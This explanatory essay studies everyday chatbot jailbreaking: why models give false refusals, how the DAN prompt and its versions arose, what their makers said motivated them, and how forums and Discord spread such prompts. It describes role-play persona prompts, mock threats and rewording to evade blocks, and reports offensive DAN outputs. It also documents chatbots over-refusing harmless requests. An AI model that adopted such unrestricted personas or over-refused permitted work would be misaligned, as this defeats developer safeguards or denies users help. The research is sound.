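# Frustration with refusals as a motive for everyday jailbreaking

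## What is everyday jailbreaking, and when is a refusal unreasonable?

Jailbreaking a chatbot means trying to make it produce something it has refused to produce or its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from owners of iPhones and similar devices who removed the manufacturer's restrictions to install their own apps. People began using it for chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December, users were sharing "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a prompt meant to make the model play an unrestricted character. Some people who jailbreak are criminals, and some are security testers paid by developers. Many others are ordinary users with their own purposes. Everyday jailbreaking means jailbreaking by these ordinary users.

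A common explanation of everyday jailbreaking is that chatbots refuse harmless requests, and users get annoyed and look for a way around the refusals. To judge that explanation, we need to understand why chatbots refuse requests at all and when they are wrong to do so.

### Why chatbots refuse, and why they misfire

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers add most of its refusals afterwards. In the simplest method they collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model until it gives refusals to requests of that sort. They mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers, so that the model does not end up declining everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimises as a weighted sum:

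α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing counts relative to helping. Many developers add a further stage of reinforcement learning that gives the model higher scores for replies that human or automated graders prefer.

Companies also run filters separate from the model. These are usually classifiers, smaller programs that check the user's message, the reply or both, and can block either one regardless of what the model would have done. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public rulebook for its models, mentions blocking specific requests and monitoring for unusual activity as precautions of this kind. Users often find it hard to tell which part of the system stopped a request.

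In April 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reported that ChatGPT refused to tell someone how to pick a lock, saying that lock-picking "is illegal and can be used for unlawful purposes". Lock-picking can be used for unlawful purposes, but it is legal in most places, at least on a person's own lock.

Mistakes like this are common because harmless requests share so much of their wording with harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a program written in Python. *XSTest* (2023), an early set of test prompts for catching such errors, attributes them to lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to a word such as "killing" and misses a safe meaning that any human reader would see at once. *XSTest* also found that giving two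 models a standing instruction to be safe made both refuse more of the harmless prompts as well as more of the dangerous ones.

Xue and colleagues tested a case close to the lock-picking one. One of their harmful training requests asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. They had another model remove the criminal intent and keep the rest, which left a question about how to get into a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then measured how often an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3 declined requests rewritten this way. Before any safety training, it declined 3.6% of them. After training on harmful requests alone (α = 1), it declined all of them, and when harmless examples carried four-fifths of the weight, it still declined 71%. The rate fell as the paraphrases moved further from the originals, reaching 45% for the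 loosest versions, as one would expect if the model had tied refusal to the innocent parts of the sentences. The experiment shows how safety training can cause unreasonable refusals, but the percentages aren't estimates for commercial chatbots, because the models were small and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

Stock refusal phrases may be part of the reason models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the replies used in safety training into a statement of refusal and a rationale, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to these refusals. Filters have a similar problem. A classifier also learns from examples, and its operator has to choose how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it. A stricter setting blocks more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones.

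### The tenant, the novelist and the burglar

Suppose three people ask the lock-picking question in the same words and all are refused. The first is a tenant locked out of her flat late at night. The reply tells her that what she wants to do is illegal, which she may well take as an accusation, and she is still locked out. The second is a novelist who wants to write a convincing burglary scene. He doesn't need working instructions, only a paragraph on what the tools look like and how long the job takes. That reply would be partial compliance, which gives general or safe help and leaves out the risky detail, but a flat refusal gives him nothing. The third is a burglar, who probably loses least, because guides to lock-picking are easy to find and the refusal delays him by a few minutes.

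For years, developers trained models to infer a user's intent from the wording of a request, without any information about who typed it, and then either comply in full or refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle this approach was at OpenAI. The company's o3 model fully answered one version of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge and refused another that asked for the same information, although neither wording proved anything about the person asking.

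Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, offers a different exercise, in which Claude imagines 1,000 users sending the same message and picks the reply that works best across all of them. Its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, the facts are easy to find, and the few with bad intentions gain little, so Claude should probably say which chemicals to keep apart and why. It should hesitate if the message asks for detailed instructions for making the gas. The exercise seems to give much the same result for lock-picking, or perhaps a more lenient one. Anthropic says elsewhere in the document that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a class to a future burglar.

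The exercise can also justify refusing innocent people. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Its example is help with biological weapons, which Claude should withhold even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research. The refusal is right even though that researcher has done nothing wrong and may be as annoyed as the tenant.

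Explaining a request doesn't settle whether it is harmless, either. The tenant can say she is locked out, but the burglar can say the same, and it is about as easy to claim falsely to be writing a novel. Anthropic still gives unverified reasons some weight because they change how likely the request is to be harmless, and it holds that a person who lies to get help takes on part of the blame for what follows. It also warns that some people use fiction as cover for harmful requests.

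### Whose rules decide

A false refusal turns down a harmless request that the developer's own rules allow. A warranted refusal turns down a request that would help someone do serious harm, as in the case of the vaccine researcher. A disputed refusal follows the developer's rules, but many adult users think it unjustified. Over-refusal is a model's tendency to give false refusals, which researchers measure as the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses.

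Refusing to discuss "legal insider trading" is a clear case of a false refusal. OpenAI's 2025 rules, which include that request as an example, say the model should never refuse unless the rules themselves require it, and company insiders can lawfully trade their own firm's shares under certain conditions. Erotic fiction about adults is the standard disputed case. The same rules barred the model from writing it outside special contexts, but OpenAI acknowledged that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and said it was looking for a way to offer one. A model that refused a novelist on these grounds was following the rules, so the novelist's disagreement was with OpenAI's policy.

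The lock-picking refusal is harder to classify because OpenAI's policy changed. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier policy under which a model was to refuse outright if a request sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or too closely resembled such a request. They consider this appropriate for the models of 2023. By that standard, ChatGPT was arguably following its rules when it declined the tenant's question, and the refusal was a disputed one. By August 2025, OpenAI had changed the test to whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A model could now, for instance, answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview of well-known tactics. Under the newer policy, refusing to say anything about how lock-picking works would be a false refusal, though a model that withheld detailed steps might still be within the rules.

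OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the rulebook around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, which suggests that most of the 2025 examples are still a fair guide.

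Written rules are also only a statement of intent. Anthropic concedes on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. The document's list of faults to avoid includes judging a request harmful from "superficial features", which nearly describes the filing-cabinet experiment.

Researchers who measure over-refusal mostly ignore the developer's rules. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes the standard tests as collections of prompts that are harmless in context but contain risky-looking language, and the people who build each test decide what is harmless. A developer can therefore score badly for refusals it intended. Users judge refusals by their own standards. When someone complains online that a refusal was ridiculous, readers can seldom tell from the complaint alone whether the refusal was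 false, disputed or warranted.

### Who counts as a jailbreaker

Everyday jailbreaking differs from crime and from paid testing in its purpose, since all three can use the same prompts. A burglar who gets round the lock-picking refusal to plan a break-in is committing or preparing a crime. A tester works by invitation. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists bounty programmes that cover weaknesses in its classifiers, along with an address to which any user can report a jailbreak. Everyday jailbreakers have neither a criminal plan nor an invitation, but what they ask for can still be harmful. Alex Albert, a computer science student whom Metz interviewed, collected jailbreak prompts as a hobby and used them to get directions for building weapons as well as better imitations of Hemingway. His motive was playful in both cases, but refusing the weapons request was warranted. An OpenAI spokesperson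 told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but that it would warn, suspend or ban users who persistently broke its policies.

Definitions of jailbreaking vary, so a figure for how many people do it means little without the definition behind it. Metz reserves the word for "intricately phrased" prompts, the kind of reusable text that people post, copy and vote on, which is what "jailbreak prompt" means here. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, count any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 906 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least weekly. Because people may jailbreak without knowing the word, they asked whether participants had ever tried to make a chatbot output something that it had intentionally refused at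 first. By that wording, the tenant is jailbreaking when she repeats her question and adds, truthfully, that the flat is hers. One respondent said that the chatbot had misread the input and "I was doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what they found.

### A claim with four links

The explanation that blames refusals is really a chain of four claims:

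1. A chatbot refuses a request.
2. The refusal annoys the user.
3. The annoyed user looks for a way round it, or writes one.
4. The user shares the way round with other people.

The easiest claim to establish is that refusals occur. Conversation logs record them, and tests with harmless prompts show that some are false refusals. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 351 of the 834 people who answered the question (42%) had encountered at least one refusal. Showing that refusals annoy people requires evidence about their feelings. Ideally, this would come from questioning users soon after a refusal, or from an experiment that gives some people a flat refusal and others partial compliance, then compares their reactions.

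Complaints about refusals are plentiful and are good evidence for these two claims, but they do not show what the person did next. An annoyed user might give up, try a search engine, switch to another chatbot, or be satisfied with writing an angry post. The wish to jailbreak can also come before the frustration. Someone who sets out to test a chatbot's limits will meet many refusals and may well complain about them.

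To show that annoyance leads to jailbreaking, a study would have to follow individual users from an ordinary request through a refusal to any attempt to get round it, and find that those who showed irritation at the refusal tried more often than those who did not. Grosse and Ebert's survey covers part of this sequence. Of the 338 people who answered its follow-up question about refused output, 231 (about two-thirds) had tried at least once to get it anyway. That is a high proportion, even though a single attempt was enough to count, but the survey did not ask whether the refusal had annoyed them. An example in Metz's article has the same gap. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. When it resisted, he used a jailbreak prompt to get a forecast. His only recorded comment on the refusal, "It just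 didn't want to tell me", could express irritation or amusement.

One person can write a jailbreak prompt that thousands copy, so the average user's feelings explain little about why such prompts are shared. Better evidence would come from asking the people who wrote and posted them whether they had first been refused something they wanted. It is not clear that Albert had been. He ran a website where visitors could submit jailbreak prompts and vote on them, and he compared getting past a refusal to unlocking the next level of a video game.

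## What did the people who made DAN say they wanted?

DAN is the best-known jailbreak prompt, and its origin is unusually well documented because reporters found several of the people who wrote it. The first was a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who posted on Reddit as u/walkerspider and gave reporters only his first name, Walker. He began testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Other users on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum were showing one another how to make the chatbot talk like a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". Walker spent about an hour and a half on his prompt and posted it there in December 2022 under the title "DAN is my new friend". It rose to the top of the forum.

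The newspapers credit Walker with the first DAN, but Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, credits the first guide to another user, u/Seabout, on 15 December. The newspapers are probably right. Seabout's post offered a "human version of DAN", which suggests that a DAN already existed. Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* also quotes Walker's first exchange, in which DAN gives the date as 14 December, the day before Seabout's post. ChatGPT normally said that it could not know the date. However, *Interrogating AI* (2024), a study of playful uses of the chatbot, describes a user who got it to display a block of text containing the current date, so DAN's answer may well have been correct.

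### From DAN to DAN 7.0

Within days, Walker's prompt began to fail. ChatGPT refused some questions even in character, including questions about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole, but the company declined to comment. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the new versions under new numbers. DAN 2.0 appeared on 16 December, and DAN 3.0, by David Blunk, on 9 January 2023.

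On 4 February a user called u/SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a mock threat against the character. A tweet about it collected almost 7,300 likes in a day, and CNBC's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) reported the story to a general audience on 6 February. CNBC's reporters found that the prompt worked "sporadically at best". Tangermann's *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT* reports that SessionGloomy soon added a note to the post saying that OpenAI might have weakened DAN 5.0, though he had not confirmed it. By 7 February, users had posted DAN 6.0, DAN 7.0 and a shorter version called SAM.

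This pace complicates the idea that refusals cause jailbreaking. A person who rewrites DAN because it has stopped working is responding to ChatGPT's refusal of the jailbreak, but may never have had an ordinary request refused.

### Complaint, play, status and curiosity

Getahun (2023) interviewed Walker, Blunk and SessionGloomy for the Insider article *Breaking ChatGPT*. Walker told her that r/ChatGPT had been full of people deliberately making "evil" versions of the chatbot and that he meant his to be neutral. He wanted the model to ignore its preset restrictions, which he said "were also limiting content that probably shouldn't have been restricted". This is a complaint about false refusals, or at least disputed ones, but Walker described it as something that "some people had been running into" and gave no example of his own.

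He sounded more curious than annoyed when he spoke to The Washington Post. He said that anyone who sees a program that can generate all types of content wants to know "What is the limit on that?" He also hoped to show that the restrictions "aren't necessarily that strict". His first exchange with DAN fits this account better than the complaint, since he asked for the date and time, which he presumably knew, and then for the chatbot's thoughts on Hitler.

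Blunk's complaint was the most measured. He fully agreed that OpenAI should take responsibility for its model, but thought it had become "too restrictive". He also told Getahun there was a "fun side" to making ChatGPT break its rules, especially for people in cyber security. According to Getahun, the makers she interviewed all criticized the filters but generally agreed that some should exist.

SessionGloomy gave different reasons at different times. In the post that launched DAN 5.0, he promised a ChatGPT "far less likely to reject prompts" over "ethical concerns", words he typed in mocking alternate capitals. A few days later he told Getahun that it had been "just a fun task", and that he had wanted to see whether he could get past the filters and how popular his post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. In a later interview with Pero, in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing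 ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, he said he had wanted to "join the leagues" of DAN creators and called jailbreaking almost a hobby. He also said that people should understand it as "a response to needless, over-the-top censorship by OpenAI". These reasons are compatible, since someone can resent a filter, enjoy beating it and want the credit, but they don't show whether he would have written the prompt without the resentment.

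The unnamed maker of DAN 6.0 told Vice he had "lots of reasons". He disliked what he saw as ChatGPT's built-in political bias, thought that exposing its failures would help programmers improve it, and wanted to remind people that there is always a way around "freedom restricting rules". Unlike Blunk's objection to where OpenAI had set its limits, this last reason is closer to an objection to having limits at all, and it would still apply if ChatGPT never gave another false refusal.

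Alex Albert, who ran the site Jailbreak Chat, collected versions of DAN and wrote other jailbreak prompts himself. In *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, an April 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had started because it was fun and that fun was still his "prevailing reason". In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and its refusals existed, he and his friends were already "poking holes" in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to get it to say funny things. When he later found the jailbreaking forums on Reddit, he recognised the same pastime.

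The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether anyone jailbroke ChatGPT to achieve a practical goal they could not reach otherwise. Albert said yes and gave the example of people who wanted advice that the model was reluctant to give and that they would otherwise have to pay a doctor or a lawyer for. He was describing cases he had come across, and they are the closest match in these interviews to the tenant with the lock.

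Albert's own complaints were about who holds power over the models. "Why does OpenAI get to determine what the model can and can't say?" he asked in Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*. In *Report #4*, an issue of his newsletter, he warned of a "slippery slope" if people relied on the model to decide which content crosses the line. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Albert found that only 7 of the roughly 70 prompts on his site still worked well on it. In the same issue, he wrote as though he and his readers had fallen behind, telling them that "we are a second-half team".

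A week later, in *Report #5*, Albert (2023) gave three more formal reasons for writing jailbreaks. He argued that a thousand amateurs would find more weaknesses than ten researchers in a laboratory, that jailbreaks exposed the biases OpenAI's later training had added, and that they drew outsiders into the debate about AI. He wrote the report after one of his tweets had been viewed more than 1.4 million times and some of the replies had asked why he did this. The report did not list fun as a reason, but when a reporter asked him much the same question for VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*, he first said that jailbreaking was "a fun thing to do" and then referred the reporter to the three reasons.

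All five people complained about OpenAI's restrictions or its control over them. Blunk, SessionGloomy and Albert also spoke of fun, Walker and Albert of curiosity, and only SessionGloomy admitted to wanting status. In the interviews, none of them described writing a prompt because ChatGPT had refused a harmless request of his own. They complained about the restrictions in general or about other people's experience of them.

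In an interview that Pero quotes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the "whole reason" for jailbreaking ChatGPT was that the company had not yet worked out how to give users enough control, and that the need would shrink as it did. The makers' accounts suggest that this was part of the reason. Altman also recalled jailbreaking an iPhone when he was young and thinking it was "so cool", which sounds closer to Albert's motives than to a customer's frustration. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the institute Data & Society, told Metz that a lot of what she was seeing was "playful hacker behavior". She placed it in a tradition going back to people who manipulated telephone systems in the 1950s, and added that jailbreak prompts can give people a sense of control over a new technology.

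### What people did with DAN

Much of what users posted was silly. DAN swore while adding one and one, and it predicted that machines would escape human control at 11:11 a.m. on 21 December 2045. SAM told someone that the world's leaders were lizards. In the Reddit thread for DAN 5.0, CNBC found mildly explicit jokes and stories. *Interrogating AI* classed 27 posts as attempts to trick ChatGPT, and in 14 of them the user simply asked it to drop its restrictions, often using the DAN prompt. Because the study was about playful interactions, it can't show what share of DAN's use was play.

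People disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse some of the other requests. CNBC's reporters asked ChatGPT for three reasons why Donald Trump was a good role model. It declined, but DAN supplied them. ChatGPT also refused to write a violent haiku, while DAN wrote one but refused to make it more violent. Many adults would think both of ChatGPT's original refusals unjustified.

The offensive output, which began with Walker's own post, is harder to reconcile with his neutral intentions. Asked about Hitler, DAN referred to "heinous atrocities" but also called him a product of his time. Walker and other users also got it to explain in which order to pull out a person's teeth to cause the most pain. SessionGloomy asked for a sentence that would break OpenAI's content rules, got one endorsing violence and discrimination, and then listed it among the things DAN 5.0 could do. Vice reports that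 users obtained a list of 20 words common in racist and homophobic arguments, and a statement that a strong dictatorship should replace democracy.

Someone who only wanted ChatGPT to stop blocking harmless content had no use for most of this. Some of it, though, was meant to show that DAN worked. The quickest way to prove that a filter is off is to ask for something it would block, and SessionGloomy's request looks like such a test. Screenshots are also a skewed record, since people post what is funny or shocking. A user who got a plain answer about a tenancy dispute from DAN would have had little reason to share it. The public examples therefore probably make DAN's output look funnier and more offensive than it usually was, and they are almost no use for estimating how many people used DAN for practical help.

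A maker's motive also doesn't limit what others do with the prompt. Albert said on the podcast that he would not publish a jailbreak unless it had produced answers to the worst requests he could think of, including how to make a weapon. A prompt that passes that test works equally well for a frustrated novelist and for someone who wants the weapon. Shashank Pandey, a 16-year-old in India who wrote jailbreak prompts because "It's just fun", told Pero that it was fine to ask out of curiosity how to make a bomb, but he trailed off when he came to people who would build and use one.

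By 2024, some people were treating DAN as a companion, a use that had little to do with complaint or mischief. One of them, Lisa, had made her own version after seeing a TikTok video. She told the BBC, in a report republished by RNZ (2024), that DAN "sounds more natural than a real person".

### Makers, copiers and reporters

These interviews come from a handful of people reporters could find who were willing to talk. Most of them spoke after their prompts had become notorious, which gave them reason to sound reasonable. By the time Walker called his version neutral in the press, its answer about Hitler had been circulating for two months. He may well have meant it to be neutral when he wrote it in December, but by February he had reason to say so either way. Walker withheld his surname to avoid harassment, and SessionGloomy withheld his name for professional reasons. Anonymity may have made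 them more candid, but it also makes their accounts harder to check.

Some of these statements are more trustworthy than others. SessionGloomy gained nothing by admitting that he was competing for popularity, so he was probably telling the truth. His sneer at "ethical concerns" is more credible because it predates the interviews, but it was also advertising to a forum where many readers disliked the filters. Albert's newsletter gained 1,304 subscribers in the week of his popular tweet. That gave him a reason to keep producing jailbreaks, but he didn't list it.

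The makers' stated motives, even if honest, could be a poor guide to why other people copied their prompts. Albert needed about a day to devise and build his first jailbreak for GPT-4. Few people would spend that long on a single refused question, so the work tends to attract those who enjoy it. Copying a finished prompt takes seconds, so a user with no interest in puzzles might easily do it to get one question answered.

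Ordinary users expressed both frustration and enjoyment. One person in the DAN 5.0 thread thought it was crazy "we have to 'bully' an AI to get it to be useful", while another loved how people were "gaslighting an AI". On Twitter, a French user recommended DAN as a way round ChatGPT's "woke and censored" side. Grosse and Ebert later surveyed ordinary users and found three motives for jailbreaking that were about equally common, whereas earlier work had emphasised entertainment.

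## How do online communities spread jailbreak prompts?

People could copy the DAN prompt from Reddit, and within a few months also from chat servers and prompt-collecting websites. The fullest record of this sharing is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three websites and two public datasets, and the paper counted 1,405 (9.3%) as jailbreak prompts.

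The researchers relied mostly on users' own labels. They took posts tagged "Jailbreak" on r/ChatGPT and treated every prompt on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum devoted to the subject, as a jailbreak prompt. Three people then classified a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones, and agreed almost perfectly. The count leaves out prompts that people posted without a tag or shared privately.

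The study also seems to miss the earliest DAN prompts. Walker posted the first DAN on r/ChatGPT in December 2022, but the study's earliest example of DAN and its close variants dates from 8 January 2023 and comes from a different forum. Its r/ChatGPT prompts start only in February. The study's date for a prompt's first appearance somewhere is therefore the date of the earliest copy the researchers' method found there.

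### Who posts the prompts

The jailbreak prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which (79%) posted only one. Another 28 accounts kept improving and posting jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active, a Discord user, shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Those 28 accounts were 3.5% of the posters but supplied roughly 250 prompts, or 18% of the total. The one-time posters together supplied more than twice as many. Some one-time posters may have shared someone else's prompt with a few words changed, but the figures don't show who wrote their prompts and who copied them.

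Only a tiny minority of the people who see jailbreak prompts post them. When Shen and colleagues collected their data, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and 183 accounts had posted the jailbreak prompts they found there, a little over one for every hundred members. On r/ChatGPT, which had 2.3 million members, 147 accounts had posted them. Membership is a rough measure of use, since many members never try a prompt and anyone can read a public forum without joining.

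So a few hobbyists who write for fun can supply many people who, like the locked-out tenant, only want an answer. This works because most of the prompts don't contain a request. Keturakis (2026) calls them "empty signifiers" in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, a close reading of jailbreak prompts as stories. The prompt prepares the model, and the user decides what to ask it. Shen and colleagues call the people who post the prompts "adversaries" and their accounts "malicious", but collected no evidence about what those people wanted.

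### Votes, version numbers and repairs

Most jailbreak prompts eventually stop working, and votes help newcomers find ones that still work. Reddit's rules page lists upvotes and downvotes among what shapes each forum's culture, and on most forums they also affect which posts people see first. According to Metz, people on Albert's site, Jailbreak Chat, voted on how well each prompt worked. Keturakis drew his examples from collections that users could rank in this way, and he thinks the rankings formed "something like a canon".

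Version numbers also help people choose a prompt, since someone who finds both DAN 5.0 and DAN 7.0 knows to try the newer one first. Comments help keep the newest version working. Shen and colleagues found that the discussion under a jailbreak prompt was often about whether it worked, so people who could repair it soon learned when it had failed. Mark Riedl, the professor who wanted the basketball forecast, told Metz that jailbreaking would be "sort of a race" between developers and users.

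To see which prompts lasted, Shen and colleagues measured how much editing it would take to turn each jailbreak prompt into each of the others, and grouped similar prompts into 131 clusters. They call these clusters "jailbreak communities". *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites the study for having identified "131 jailbreak communities" on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, which sounds like 131 groups of people rather than 131 groups of similar texts.

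About nine in ten of the families were small, with fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared a small family across two sources over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared a large one across seven sources over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that once a prompt has proved effective, people spread it and write variants of it.

Their tests support this only in part. They tried 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from the rest on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and counted how often it answered questions that OpenAI's rules told it not to answer. Prompts from the large families succeeded 69% of the time on average, and the others 64%. Of the prompts from large families, 27% worked more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of the rest. Popular prompts tended to work somewhat better, but plenty of obscure ones worked just as well.

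Makers also wrote longer prompts over time. The average jailbreak prompt was 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. Average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant link between a prompt's length and its success. Makers seem to have responded to each update by adding text without knowing which parts mattered.

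### When publicity ruins a prompt

Developers can also read public forums, so OpenAI can easily find and block a prompt that thousands of people vote for. Greg Brockman, the company's president, reposted one of Albert's tweets about jailbreaking and wrote that one reason OpenAI released its models was "democratized red teaming", in which the public tests a system by attacking it.

People join Discord servers by invitation, and Shen and colleagues found some members explicitly asking one another not to repost prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Half of the most effective prompts from outside the large families also came from Discord. Keeping a prompt private made it last longer for members, but also kept it from frustrated strangers who might have used it. This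 secrecy fits poorly with the idea that people share jailbreak prompts mainly to help others get past unreasonable refusals.

The largest drop in jailbreak success in the study came with the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. Prompts from the large families succeeded 69% of the time on the March version and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the November version. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with one of the old prompts, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. Without a jailbreak prompt, each of the three versions answered about 41% of the test questions. OpenAI therefore appears to have blocked the jailbreak prompts without changing how often the model refused ordinary users.

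The researchers easily got around the block by rewording the old prompts, and typically needed fewer than ten attempts to do better than the originals. A hobbyist could do this in an evening or less, but someone who had copied a prompt to get one question answered might well give up or wait for someone else to post a repaired version.

### From forums to websites

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's new jailbreak prompts. From September onwards, other websites supplied more than 75%. Before September, prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached those websites an average of 23 days later. Some of the newer families of similar prompts appeared on only one website.

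The "websites" in this study are mostly FlowGPT, where users post prompts and label them by type. The study's data from Jailbreak Chat end in May 2023, when the site stopped updating, and its data from the third site, AIPRM, end in June. FlowGPT supplied 405 of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts, more than any other source. The shift did occur in this sample, but it may reflect one site's success as much as a general change in habits.

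FlowGPT also let users talk to an already unrestricted character without copying anything. Shen and colleagues noticed people packaging a jailbreak prompt with a model and offering the two as a kind of service, while the forums served more to advertise it. FlowGPT asked uploaders to say which model each prompt was for, and 90% of the jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5, the chatbot that ordinary users had. Only 3% were for GPT-4, which cost money to use.

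### What the test questions leave out

None of this shows what people asked after using a jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues tested the prompts with 390 "forbidden questions" that came from GPT-4 rather than from users. They gave the model descriptions of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited, had it write 30 questions for each that it could not answer under the policy, and checked that the questions were relevant. The success rates therefore measure what the prompts could do, regardless of what real users asked.

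The results are still useful for one part of the argument about frustration. Albert had described people who jailbroke ChatGPT to get advice they would otherwise have to buy from a doctor or a lawyer. Several of the 13 categories cover such advice, and the table compares how often the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered in those categories and in two categories of crime.

| Kind of question | No jailbreak prompt | Average over 55 jailbreak prompts |
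|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5% | 52% |
| Fraud | 1% | 63% |
| Health consultation | 60% | 62% |
| Legal opinion | 78% | 78% |
| Financial advice | 80% | 75% |

A typical jailbreak prompt made ChatGPT much more likely to answer questions about crime, but hardly more likely to give advice. This was partly because ChatGPT already answered most requests for advice, and partly because some jailbreak prompts made it less likely to answer. The best prompts got an answer to nearly every question in every category. But on average, a user who wanted legal advice would have done as well asking directly as using a well-known prompt picked at random. If people kept using such prompts for advice, they were either choosing them carefully or asking questions that GPT-4 had not generated.

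The questions GPT-4 wrote were probably tamer than what people typed. Without any jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 77% of the questions in the pornography category, although users complained constantly that it would not write erotic fiction.

One accidental result gives a better clue to at least one prompt writer's motive. ChatGPT readily answered a plain request for a series of political campaign emails. When the researchers added a jailbreak prompt from FlowGPT, it declined, saying its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires, not writing email campaigns". The prompt's writer evidently wanted sexual role-play, and refusing that is closer to a disputed refusal than to a false one.

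### The Reddit ban and the move to Discord

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tried to monitor this activity as it happened, collecting 198 ways of getting round models' safeguards from online communities between January and May 2025. Drawing on earlier research, they write that Reddit users share first findings, Discord users test them together in real time, and people then store the successful ones on the code-hosting site GitHub and publicise them on Twitter (now X). Their software also monitored security researchers' accounts and collections of academic work, so the 198 items mix everyday jailbreaking with professional testing.

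Reddit's part in this shrank in December 2025, when it banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The forum had more than 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site that reported the ban the same day. Reddit posted a notice that the forum had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. It isn't obvious how posting a prompt for ChatGPT does that. PiunikaWeb had no explanation from Reddit, but it mentioned speculation that the company was worried about its data-sharing deals with firms such as OpenAI. One user complained on X that the forum had received no warning.

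X was changing its own rules at about the same time. PiunikaWeb reports that terms taking effect on 15 January 2026 forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls, and that users who break the rule could lose their accounts. X's summary for users, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". That wording suggests X mainly wanted to protect its own products, including the chatbot Grok, and doesn't make clear whether users may post prompts meant for ChatGPT. X's terms changed again on 9 October 2026, but *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists no change to the prohibition.

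PiunikaWeb wrote that this "looks like a coordinated effort" by the major platforms, but it offers no evidence that they acted together. Two companies could easily have reached similar decisions separately.

PiunikaWeb reports that displaced Reddit users were already filling Discord servers on the day of the ban and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, though it gives no numbers. If the pattern of 2023 holds, prompts will now reach the public more slowly and may last longer before developers notice them. The ban probably hurts casual users most, because committed hobbyists can get an invitation to a server, while someone annoyed by a single refusal used to find r/ChatGPTJailbreak with a web search. The ban also makes jailbreaking harder to study, since researchers can no longer follow the largest public forum on the subject.

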